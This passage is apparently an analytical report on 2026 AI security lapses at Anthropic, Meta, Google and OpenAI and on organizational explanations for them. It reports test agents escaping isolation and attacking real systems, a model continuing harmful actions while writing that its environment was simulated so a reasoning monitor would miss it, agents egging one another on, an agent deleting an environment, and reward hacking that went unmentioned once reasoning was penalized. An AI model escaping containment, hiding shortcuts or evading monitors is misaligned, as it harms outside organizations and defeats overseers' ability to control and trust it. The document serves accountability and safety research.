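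Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, whereas Claude had used a connection that was already open. This counts in Claude's favor, but it makes Anthropic's lapse harder to excuse, because an open connection can be found by testing for it and an unknown flaw is difficult to guard against.

### Did Anthropic require the control elsewhere?

In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Among other changes, Anthropic blocked all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and monitored its internal coding agents.

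Anthropic wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations," especially those run by third parties. This nearly fits the definition of careless deployment, because the company restricted internet access on its own machines but did not check that a partner had done the same. It is less clear that the April incident fits, because Anthropic did not say when it began blocking outbound traffic, and the incident may have come first. But one of the others happened in June, when the effort was well advanced.

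Diffuse ownership explains this gap better than production pressure does, since a company that halts most new features for security has shown that it will accept delay. Two companies shared responsibility for isolating the tests, they misunderstood each other, and neither checked. But "misunderstanding" is Anthropic's word, and Anthropic has not published what each side thought the other was doing.

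Casar (2026), the congressman who had also questioned OpenAI, asked Anthropic whether anyone at either company had noticed unusual traffic before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. According to his September 2 follow-up letter, Anthropic's first reply did not address this. Casar also saw nothing in the reply to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

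Anthropic's usual method of checking tests makes that criticism plausible. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A random 1% sample of transcripts would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of those six runs (1 − 0.99^6). A 10% sample would have about a 47% chance, and the reviewer would still have to recognize the problem. Anthropic did not give the size of its sample.

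### What the first search missed

In August, Anthropic's staff were collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently, when they found a set of tests with internet access that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported in September that it had then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other incident as serious as the four. This is reassuring, although Anthropic relied on one of its own models to judge the conduct of others, much as Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI.

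Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July, it had said Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

Anthropic's researchers had meanwhile rerun parts of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful software. When they edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was using the real internet, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept taking harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

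Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in the safety reports it publishes with new models. Its specialists knew that Claude sometimes behaved recklessly, but the tests depended on a single barrier that nobody had checked. The connection between these facts is easier to see in hindsight, and Anthropic says its pre-release testing had not led it to expect misbehavior this severe. Working isolation would probably have prevented the break-ins, whatever the model's faults.

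Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, including tests run by partners, and added several controls before resuming them. A new classifier can block an attempt to leave the test environment and alert a person. Partners must commit to verifying that the test environment is isolated before every test, monitoring runs as they happen and stating what is off limits. Anthropic also asks them to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents that can't finish a task as intended tend to look for other ways.

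The new controls have a known weakness. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the earlier incidents, monitors that can block actions reliably caught the behavior, but monitors that check a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to class its actions as harmless.

METR's investigation should be a stronger check than the six-day outside review at OpenAI. Anthropic says METR has at least eight weeks and may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic employees may also share confidential information with METR's investigators.

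The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* mentions a separate incident in which unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Whether this was careless depends on which check failed and whether Anthropic required that check for its other restricted systems.

### Meta and the shared tester

Meta confirmed its incident on August 5, the same day The Information reported it, citing unnamed sources. According to The News's account of that report, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an unidentified company and altered its internal systems. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta said "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given the model internet access.

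A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Meta was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Meta doesn't seem to have published one, so it is unclear when the break-in happened, how Meta learned of it and what it has changed. It is also unclear whether Meta checks that its own test environments are isolated, so there isn't enough evidence to call the lapse careless in the strict sense.

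In its statement, Meta blamed Irregular for the mistake. Anthropic, which had used the same tester, said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's position is more useful because a developer decides who may run its unreleased models and can require a network check first. PBS reported that Irregular called for closer cooperation across the AI industry.

The Next Web concluded that Anthropic's four incidents were a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. Anthropic and Meta shared a tester, Irregular. If one mistake at Irregular caused both companies' incidents, they are weaker evidence of a widespread habit among developers than if each company had left a connection open in its own laboratory. They still show that two large developers handed models to an outside company without noticing that the models could reach the internet.

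### Google penalizes reasoning it meant to leave alone

Google's lapse occurred in training and concerned the written reasoning that developers monitor for signs of misbehavior such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. Penalizing a model for writing about shortcuts can teach it to stop mentioning them while continuing to take them. Google therefore has a rule against penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

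*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Yet signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

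Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise in signs of hacking means it took 26% more of them by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Taken without mention | 11 | 46 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |

On these assumptions, the number of shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. The much larger fall in hacking-related words suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention. A monitor that searched for those words would have suggested far less cheating even though the model was cheating more.

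Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This compares two runs, and the affected one was small, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

Google made an error in carrying out a rule it already held, but the affected run was not part of any production model, so this wasn't careless deployment. The newness of the technology is a poor excuse for the error. It is also an easy error to make, since it only requires applying the penalty to the wrong part of the model's output.

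Anthropic disclosed that it had made the same mistake. In a fraction of its training runs, it had accidentally trained on a model's reasoning, which it works hard to avoid. It traced this to several misconfigurations in its production training software. The company also said that by spring 2026 its teams were creating training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false positives.

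This is unusually direct evidence, from the company itself, that work came in faster than reviewers could check it. It supports the speed explanation better than anything known about the break-ins does. But Anthropic doesn't mention a deadline or an overruled objection in its account, and the backlog could have come from unplanned growth.

### How the lapses came to light

| Lapse | When it happened | How it was found | Who made it public |
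|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April 2026 | A search prompted by OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic, July 30 |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January 2026 | Staff were gathering records for METR | Anthropic, September |
| Anthropic's training on reasoning | By April 2026 | Anthropic's own checks | Anthropic, August 31 |
| Meta's break-in | Unclear | Unclear | The Information, then Meta, August 5 |
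| Google's penalty on reasoning | Unclear | Google's analysis of an existing run | Google, October 13 |

No alarm revealed Anthropic's break-ins when they happened. Hugging Face noticed its own intruder, which led to OpenAI's disclosure, and that disclosure led Anthropic to search. If Hugging Face had missed its intruder, as the organizations Claude broke into did, Anthropic might not have searched until much later. Still, nobody forced Anthropic to search, or to publish its findings within a week.

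Anthropic has the longest list of known lapses in this group, and it disclosed most of them itself. In its August risk report, it disclosed another, an unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes the result will look worse than one that searches none, so the number of disclosed incidents partly reflects how hard each developer looked and how much it was willing to admit.

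Anthropic's disclosures are incomplete too. Casar complained that the company had not said how often in the past year a model running inside it had acted outside its permitted environment, and asked whether it could confirm that the three break-ins were the only ones. Anthropic had found a fourth in August but did not mention it in its August 31 post. The company may have needed time to warn those affected.

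A developer that has announced no incident may have had none. It may also have run no such tests, not searched its records, searched and missed something, or found a break-in and not disclosed it. Silence is some evidence that no incident occurred, and it is stronger evidence if the company would probably have found and announced one.

Suppose half of 100 developers have had a break-in, and 40% of those would find and announce it. Then 80 developers stay silent, and 30 of them have had a break-in. The chance that a silent developer has had one is about 38%, not far below the original 50%. If 90% of those with a break-in would find and announce it, only 5 of the 55 silent developers would have had one, or about 9%.

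The real percentages are unknown. Anthropic has identified four break-ins, but its first search found only three of them, even though the company badly wanted to know the answer. A developer that reports no incidents deserves much less credit if it has not described any search. To make their records comparable, developers would have to say how many tests they ran with and without internet access, how many transcripts they searched and what they counted as an incident.

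## Which causes recur and which explanations fit

The table below compares the disclosed cases and separates established causes from those only suggested. A cause is "documented" if the organization admitted it, an official investigation found it, or journalists saw internal records of it. It is "alleged" if insiders or outside commentators asserted or inferred it, and "unknown" if nobody has published good evidence either way. A "stranded warning" is one that reached somebody in the organization but not the people who could act on it.

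| | Speed pressure | Diffuse ownership | AI work outside security governance | Ignored or stranded warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancies | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Alleged | Unknown | Alleged | Documented |
| Amazon | Alleged | Unknown | Alleged | Alleged |
| OpenAI | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Anthropic, Meta and Google | Unknown | Documented | Documented | Documented |

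Only the OpenAI case has documentation of speed pressure, though commentators often assume it in the others. At the consultancies, they inferred haste from the mistakes themselves. Microsoft had a launch date and Amazon had a target for using AI, but nobody has connected either to the missing control. Anthropic admitted that its teams built training tasks faster than it could vet them. That is close to evidence of speed pressure, but the company mentioned no deadline or rival, so its cell in the table stays "unknown".

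Warnings that were ignored or never reached anyone who could act on them are the best-documented cause, partly because scanners and alarms create records automatically, while a manager's wish to finish by Friday may leave no record. The difference between the columns therefore reflects both how common each cause is and how well organizations record it.

Seven of the eight "documented" cells belong to OpenAI and the other frontier developers, mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their own failures. The consultancies have none, but this doesn't show that they were better organized, because they have published almost nothing about how their lapses happened.

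The documented gaps in governance are also narrower than those in the original proposal, in which whole AI teams escape review. Security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic covered much of their companies' AI work but missed part of it. OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents but not its hacking tests. Anthropic restricted internet access on its own machines but overlooked tests that a partner ran.

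### The evidence of speed pressure at OpenAI

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. In messages the newspaper viewed, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. OpenAI's own accounts of the break-in mention no deadline.

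The OpenAI case is the only AI case with a specific warning about a missing control, a decision not to act on it, and a deadline given as the reason. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company takes every security report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the article.

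The emails don't explain every later decision. Nobody has shown that a release date influenced the staff who let the test continue on June 27 or restarted testing on July 7. Also, most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The problem may be older than any of these deadlines. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. If those concerns were similar to later ones, a lasting preference for speed explains them better than a single release date does.

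### Faults in the AI and faults in the organization

In some of these incidents, an AI system misbehaved, which could make the organization seem less to blame. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes into three types. System factors, such as training methods and standing instructions, come from development. Contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information available, belong to a particular use. Cognitive errors are failures in what an agent notices, understands, decides or does, and the term doesn't assume a humanlike mind.

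The framework is for agents, but it also works for a simpler AI tool such as McKinsey's Lilli:

| | OpenAI's break-in | Amazon's December interruption | McKinsey's Lilli |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training had rewarded some cheating | None published | Standing instructions stored where an intruder could change them |
| Contextual factors | Possibly unsolvable tasks and a shared password for an internal service | A role with broader permissions than expected | Endpoints without a login |
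| Cognitive errors | Agents adopted one another's goals | Kiro chose to delete the environment, according to employees | None known |

An example from OpenAI illustrates a cognitive error. One agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after noting that this was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI uses the example to show how agents could draw one another into unintended behavior.

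The framework by Ezell and colleagues has no separate category for management decisions. Its categories begin with the design of the AI system, although the paper mentions an aviation scheme with "organizational influences" as the top of its four levels. For each entry in the table, we therefore still have to ask who chose or allowed it. For example, OpenAI deliberately gave many research jobs the same password for the internal software service. Its training process also rewarded an agent for copying a hidden answer, because nobody had noticed the gap the agent used. Both have causes inside the organization, although the framework classes the first as a contextual factor and the second as a system factor.

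Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the OpenAI agents "rogue" because the word draws attention away from management. They warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behavior may end up helping the company defend itself. This worry is reasonable, but the model also had real faults. According to 杨, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, blames both weak security and sloppy training that made the models prone to such behavior.

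At OpenAI, both the model's behavior and the weak isolation mattered. A better-behaved model might have stayed out of Hugging Face despite the weak isolation, and working isolation would probably have contained even the badly behaved model. But neither Lilli nor the AI in Microsoft's Recall misbehaved. Model misbehavior therefore can't explain all these cases, and a general explanation has to come from the organizations.

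### Did leaders decide that the risk was worth taking?

On the "amoral calculator" view, leaders understand the danger and accept it because they expect to gain more than they lose. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes the standard version, in which managers break a law whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty they expect. Applied to a safety control, the rule is to leave it out when:

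cost of the control > reduction in the chance of an incident × the company's loss from an incident

Leaders don't have to be unusually wicked to deploy AI carelessly, because much of the harm may fall on other people. Suppose better monitoring would delay a release, costing the company $10 million, and cut the chance of a serious incident from 3% to 1%. An incident would cost the company $200 million and outsiders another $500 million. The monitoring would save the company $4 million on average (0.02 × $200 million), which is less than the delay costs, so the company releases the system without it. If outsiders' losses are included, the average saving is $14 million (0.02 × $700 million), enough to justify the monitoring.

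The same calculation favors cheap controls. If an hour of work on a login costs $200 and lowers the chance of a $1 million leak by one percentage point, it saves $10,000 on average. A company that makes this calculation should therefore skip expensive controls and keep cheap ones. It should also have records of comparing the risk with the benefit, and add controls when penalties rise.

This explanation fits the consultancies poorly, because they left out some of the cheapest controls in computing and put their reputation for good advice at risk. Checking every endpoint may cost far more than adding one login, and the firms may have decided how much checking to pay for. But every organization limits its security budget, and doing so isn't amoral in itself.

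The OpenAI case fits much better. Monitoring would have taken time and computing power, and executives reportedly put the release schedule first. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, calls this a greedy company's bad choice and compares it to the Ford Pinto scandal. Ford's documents weighed the cost of redesigning a car against a monetary value for the people who would die in it. The OpenAI emails are weaker evidence, because they don't show that executives expected a break-in and judged the harm acceptable. The executives may have trusted the isolation to prevent one.

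In August, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the incident was costing OpenAI millions. OpenAI also delayed its most advanced training runs and locked away the model behind most of the attack. If executives did weigh the costs, they probably underestimated them. This weakens the idea that carelessness was cheap, but it doesn't refute the amoral calculator view, which is about the costs leaders expect.

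Research on earlier misconduct gives the view limited support. Vaughan cites price-fixing executives in the electrical equipment industry who admitted they knew they were breaking the law. But a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies found that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only two, and interviews with managers suggested that most didn't think much about penalties. Public bodies don't earn profits, so the 17 cases are weaker evidence about companies. Vaughan also suspects that the price-fixers were partly following their industry's habits, in which case even this classic example only partly supports the view.

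### Did standards slip?

Normalization of deviance can occur without anyone deciding that a serious danger is worth accepting. If it occurred, the organization's records should show growing exceptions, each with a written reason that looked sound at the time. The amoral calculator view doesn't predict this gradual change, because a large benefit could justify a large risk on the first day.

Vaughan describes how each case of booster damage at NASA looked like a local problem. Engineers found the cause, fixed it, and saw flights come back undamaged before something new went wrong. OpenAI's staff may likewise have treated each trick by a cheating model as a separate fault to fix. If so, Vaughan's later description of the *Challenger* accident as the result of "mistake, not misconduct" would also fit OpenAI.

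The escalation at OpenAI was gradual too. According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a file to the internal software service on April 20. They left a message there on May 12, used the service to reach the internet by May 26, and took control of it on June 26. But investigators reconstructed most of this afterwards. OpenAI has reported only three occasions before the break-in when its staff noticed signs of the escalation: in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. The leaders responding in July also did not know about the message board that a team had seen in May, so it is unclear whether anyone saw enough of the escalation to grow used to it.

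The two employees who emailed the executives also complicate the explanation that standards had slipped, because they still thought the monitoring was inadequate. Their managers may have become used to testing without adequate monitoring, but a manager who hears an objection and overrules it has made a choice, even if habit made that choice easier.

Normalization explains the consultancies even less well, because people can only get used to a flaw they have noticed, and no one has shown that anybody at McKinsey had noticed the missing login.

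Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to test whether safety standards are slipping at AI companies. If they are, safety policies should become more permissive over time, and the changes should follow competitors' moves. If the companies are learning instead, the changes should follow new safety information. Barkett and colleagues concede that the known evidence fits both explanations. Policy revisions made during quiet periods would be the most informative, because almost any company tightens its rules after a public embarrassment.

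### Did responsibility fall between teams?

When responsibility is spread across teams, a serious lapse can occur even if each team does its own job properly. If this was the cause, mistakes should cluster where work passes from one group to another, and each group should name another as responsible for the missing control. Putting one person in charge should then reduce the lapses even if deadlines and staff stay the same, while relieving production pressure would do little to reduce them.

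The clearest example is Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular, its outside tester, over isolating the test machines. OpenAI's July restart also fits well, because one part of the company lacked information that another had seen. OpenAI now wants clearer ownership of safety, security and alignment concerns in its response to incidents, but it doesn't say this about the original choice to leave the tests unmonitored.

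Specific people seem to have been responsible for that earlier choice. The two employees reached top executives, who replied. 杨 reports that OpenAI insiders said its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions. With so few people in charge, diffuse responsibility is a poor explanation for why nobody acted on the emails.

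This explanation also fits Microsoft's leaked link poorly, for a different reason. The company's scanner was meant to catch such links and did catch this one, but it recorded the finding wrongly, and naming another owner would not have fixed that.

Large projects always divide responsibility, including the ones that go well, so an investigator who looks for teams with overlapping duties will nearly always find them. The useful evidence would be a message or interview from before the incident in which someone assumes that another team has handled the control. No such record is public for any of the cases.

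### Were the experts in the wrong place?

An organization can have excellent specialists who never see the system that needs their expertise, or who miss one danger because they are checking for another. McKinsey's legal and risk professionals may have checked Lilli for privacy and copyright problems while nobody tested the endpoints. Recall's developers protected its data against a stolen laptop but not against malware. OpenAI's on-call staff may have considered hacking normal during a hacking test.

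If misplaced expertise is the cause, an organization should do well inside its specialty and make basic mistakes just outside it. Its experts should recognize the problem quickly once someone points it out. McKinsey, BCG and Bain each fixed their systems within about two days of hearing from CodeWall, and Microsoft disabled its leaked link in two days. These quick fixes are only modest evidence, because nearly any competent company can fix a missing login quickly, whatever caused it.

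Vaughan found something similar in the teleconference held the night before the *Challenger* launch. Some of the experts on the call had information that might have changed the decision, but they kept quiet because they had not worked on the boosters recently or thought others knew more. Inviting specialists to a meeting is therefore not enough if nobody asks them to look for the particular danger.

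Amazon's December interruption is harder to explain this way. If employees are right that changes normally needed a second approval, Amazon already had the relevant knowledge where it was needed but lacked a way to enforce the rule on agents.

Misplaced expertise fits the consultancies and Recall better than the other organizational explanations. But it is suspiciously easy to apply, because after almost any failure an investigator can say that the right expert was elsewhere. A fairer test would assign security reviewers to some AI projects at random and compare those projects with others that follow the usual process. If misplaced expertise is the main problem, the reviewed projects should have far fewer missing controls, even under the same deadlines.

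### Is there anything unusual about AI projects?

Perhaps these organizations were no more careless with AI than with other software. New software often has flaws, large organizations run a lot of it, and the public hears about it when somebody finds a flaw at a famous organization. These organizations would then seem unusually careless with AI mostly because of which failures people find and report.

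Many of the technical details support this. D'Angelo notes that Lilli also reportedly let one user reach another's records without checking permission, a flaw common enough that security specialists have a standard name for it. OpenAI's research network had familiar weaknesses too. One was the shared password. Another was an already public flaw in Linux, which agents exploited to take over a machine on July 19, according to OpenAI. At Microsoft, an ordinary maintenance tool had a similar link that granted too much access.

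If AI projects are no different from other software projects, a company's AI systems should lack required controls about as often as its other new software. Under the other explanations, the rates could differ, and they must differ if AI teams work outside security governance. Google's mistake of penalizing a model's written reasoning has no close equivalent in ordinary software, and Amazon's agent exposed a problem that mattered less when only people used the permissions. The idea that AI projects are no different therefore explains missing logins and exposed passwords better than it explains problems with training and agents.

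Even where this explanation fits, it doesn't excuse the organizations. A company that fails to require a login on its chatbot and its travel system equally often is careless with both. If a familiar flaw does more damage in an AI system, as D'Angelo argued about Lilli, giving that system the same care as other systems may not be enough.

### Why famous firms fill the record

Selection bias affects every comparison in this area. CodeWall asked an AI model to suggest well-known targets, and journalists have more reason to write about McKinsey than about a small accounting firm. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases contain only what news outlets report or people volunteer.

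Famous firms can look unusually careless because their lapses are more likely to become public. Suppose 100 famous firms and 10,000 ordinary ones each have a 10% chance of running a careless AI system, so that 10 famous firms and 1,000 ordinary ones do. If half of the famous firms' lapses become public but only one in 200 of the others do, the public learns of five cases from each group. Famous firms then account for half of the known cases, even though they are only about 1% of all firms and no more careless than the rest.

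Which causes look common also depends partly on how companies investigate their failures. A company that investigates itself can find warnings that never reached the people who could act on them. When a company issues only a two-sentence statement, outsiders have to guess the cause, and they usually guess haste. Like the breach surveys, these cases lack a comparison group of similar organizations in which nothing went wrong.

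### The rates and records that would settle it

The most useful figure would be the rate of security incidents in a firm's AI systems compared with its other systems that are equally new, equally exposed to outsiders and hold similarly sensitive data. Missing controls would be a useful second measure, since AI systems may have more incidents because attackers prefer to target them.

The firms would also need to count many systems. Suppose 12 of a company's 200 new AI systems lack a required login, compared with 4 of its 200 other new systems. The rate is three times as high for AI, but with so few cases this is only borderline evidence that AI projects are worse. Several large firms would probably have to combine their figures.

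If the rates were equal, there would be little reason to look for a cause specific to AI. If the AI rate were higher, investigators would still need records from before each launch to tell whether deadlines, unclear ownership or misplaced experts were responsible. Those records would need to include who reviewed the system, who objected, what answer they got and who approved it.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep logs of an agent's activity, descriptions of its tools, and records of system changes. These would help distinguish a model's mistake from a bad instruction or an unsafe tool, but investigators would also need approval records. Many developers keep detailed logs for only a short time, so evidence about a two-year lapse may already be gone.

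Vaughan could challenge the accepted account of *Challenger* because she had more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents and over 9,000 pages of sworn interviews. The public record of the AI cases is mostly what companies chose to publish, plus a few quoted emails and notes. In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs.

Official inquiries may reveal much more. Besides the Senate and California investigations, Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida. If investigators obtain the executives' emails from the spring and the messages about the July 7 restart, they could find out whether the same deadline led to both decisions. No comparable inquiry into McKinsey, BCG or Bain is public.

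## What the cases predict about frontier developers

If the known lapses came from the way companies are organized, more should follow wherever the same conditions remain. Barkett and colleagues argued in September 2026 that these conditions are acute at frontier developers, though they didn't accuse the developers of indifference. They argued that a company can complete every safety evaluation it promised and still drift toward disaster, because the kind of drift Vaughan found at NASA happens through official procedures.

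### Why frontier developers might drift

Besides *Challenger*, Barkett and colleagues draw on Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019. The Boeing case is the closest to AI. After Airbus announced a competing aircraft, Boeing chose to modify an old design because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new one. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. Boeing first intended the software to act only in rare situations, but then gave it more control over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In both crashes, faulty sensor data triggered the software and the pilots could not override it.

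The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, was supposed to check the design. But Boeing employees, acting as the FAA's representatives, did much of the safety analysis. When FAA engineers raised concerns, FAA managers overruled them.

Barkett and colleagues see a similar arrangement at AI companies, and this is the most convincing part of their argument. A frontier developer writes its own safety policy, tests its own models and decides whether the results justify delaying a release. People learn to evaluate these models mainly by building them, so outsiders fall further behind each year.

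The cases also give good reason to think that past success can mislead frontier developers. When a model passes its tests and no disaster follows, its developer may conclude that both the model and the tests were sound. But that record is weaker evidence about the next model, which is more capable. NASA flew much the same boosters each time, so its record was more relevant to the next launch.

The rest of the argument is weaker. Deadlines and division of labor exist at nearly every competitive company, including airlines with excellent safety records, so finding them at AI developers doesn't show how likely a disaster is. The phrase "erosion of independent oversight" also doesn't fit the industry well, because it never had much independent oversight.

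Barkett and colleagues admit they have no proof, because the full record of this kind of drift becomes visible only after a disaster. The evidence they cite, including resignations by safety researchers and rewritten safety policies, also fits organizations that are learning.

### Do safety policies follow evidence or rivals?

Their proposed test depends on whether published safety policies become more permissive, and whether revisions follow competitors' moves or new safety information.

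*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) covers roughly half of this test, measuring the direction of the changes but not their timing. It compares twelve pairs of consecutive policy versions from seven developers. Of 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for dangerous AI research ability used to mention doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress and now refers only to "historical rates".

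The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each counts as a strengthening, the share of weakenings falls to 48% (230 of 479), which looks much less like a general retreat. The coding also needs an independent check, because Claude models did the first round and all the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes.

Zhu also compared each change with the developer's own account of the revision. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings in these accounts, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Structural secrecy could explain why a company overlooks some changes, but not why it overlooks the unflattering ones more often. Zhu thinks the pattern fits organizations that present themselves to outsiders as more orderly than they are, but doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

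Developers weakened some of their safety commitments publicly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes xAI for replacing "would" with "may" without a clear justification, but notes that Anthropic explained its changes when version 3 of its policy dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally. Such a commitment matters most when rivals keep going, so dropping it is at least consistent with competitive pressure.

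The direction of a policy change can't settle the question, because a company may loosen a rule after learning that it was useless. The timing of the change would help, and researchers can study it. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) compared the timing of AI companies' privacy policy changes with that of product releases and regulatory actions, and found that the changes came close to releases but often lagged behind regulation. However, a privacy policy has to change when a new product collects new data, so this finding is weak evidence about safety promises. No published study seems to have made the same comparison for safety policies.

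Anyone testing whether developers revise their policies in response to rivals' releases will have to account for coincidences. Suppose a developer's rivals release 12 major models a year at random times. The chance that at least one release falls in the 30 days before a given policy revision is about 63% (1 − e^(−12 × 30/365)), so nearly two thirds of revisions would look like responses to a rival even if the developer ignored its rivals.

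Following a rival can also be good. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can raise standards. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in it. This is his account of his own company's good influence, but the mechanism is plausible. Researchers would therefore need to look at what each revision changed as well as its date. A company that tightens its isolation rules after a break-in is probably learning, even if the break-in happened at another company.

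### How frontier developers differ from ordinary firms

Frontier developers employ people who study these dangers, which helps. Barkett and colleagues concede that the AI field understands its risks much better than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. But understanding the risks doesn't remove the pressure to move quickly. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. They wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

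Unlike an O-ring, an AI agent can act against the controls placed on it, which makes those controls more likely to fail. An agent with a difficult task may try one way around them after another. If each test run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, 30,000 runs have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9999^30,000). A control that would survive years of ordinary use could therefore fail in a week of testing. However, developers can sometimes tell what an agent is trying to do by reading its written reasoning.

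Frontier developers also rely heavily on internal deployment, which means using a model for research, testing or staff work inside the company that built it. This lets a company find dangerous behavior before millions of customers use the model, but it puts the newest models where outsiders can see the least. Test models may also run without the protections that customers get, as the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins showed.

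Fast change mostly makes careful deployment harder. By the time reviewers understand one model, their colleagues may be testing the next, and a control designed for the old one may no longer be enough. One benefit is that people have less time to get used to a particular defect, but standards can slip quickly even when that doesn't happen, as they did at JPMorgan.

The shortage of outside inspectors is also a problem, and it makes the other differences harder to judge. An airline can't decide whether outsiders investigate a crash, but OpenAI set the period that outsiders could review after its break-in, and nobody required Anthropic to search its old test records.

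### Four predictions about future lapses

| Future lapses should... | Evidence against the prediction | Difficulty in testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster in internal and pre-release work | Public products have as many lapses for the same amount of use | Outsiders rarely see internal lapses, and companies find more wherever they search |
| Involve controls the company already uses elsewhere | Most lapses required a control that nobody there had thought of | Companies seldom publish their internal rules |
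| Follow warnings that some team already held | No dated record from before the lapse mentions the problem | In hindsight, many ordinary messages look like warnings |
| Lead to reforms that assign ownership | Companies make only technical repairs | Companies often name somebody after an embarrassment, whatever caused it |

These predictions summarize past incidents, so their fit with OpenAI and Anthropic is not evidence for them. Only cases that nobody used to write the predictions can test them. Those could include an old break-in that a company discloses next year.

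A few cases won't be enough, because even if only half of all lapses followed an earlier warning, at least eight of the next ten would do so by chance about 5% of the time. Investigators would also have to decide in advance what counts as a warning. They should count a specific report, such as an email that nobody monitors a particular test, but not an employee's general worry about security.

The prediction about known controls is probably the most useful. If most new lapses involve attacks nobody foresaw, the main problem is the difficulty of the technology, and better organization would prevent only some of them. The prediction about ownership is the least useful, because a company would announce a new person in charge whether it had learned or only wanted to look as if it had.

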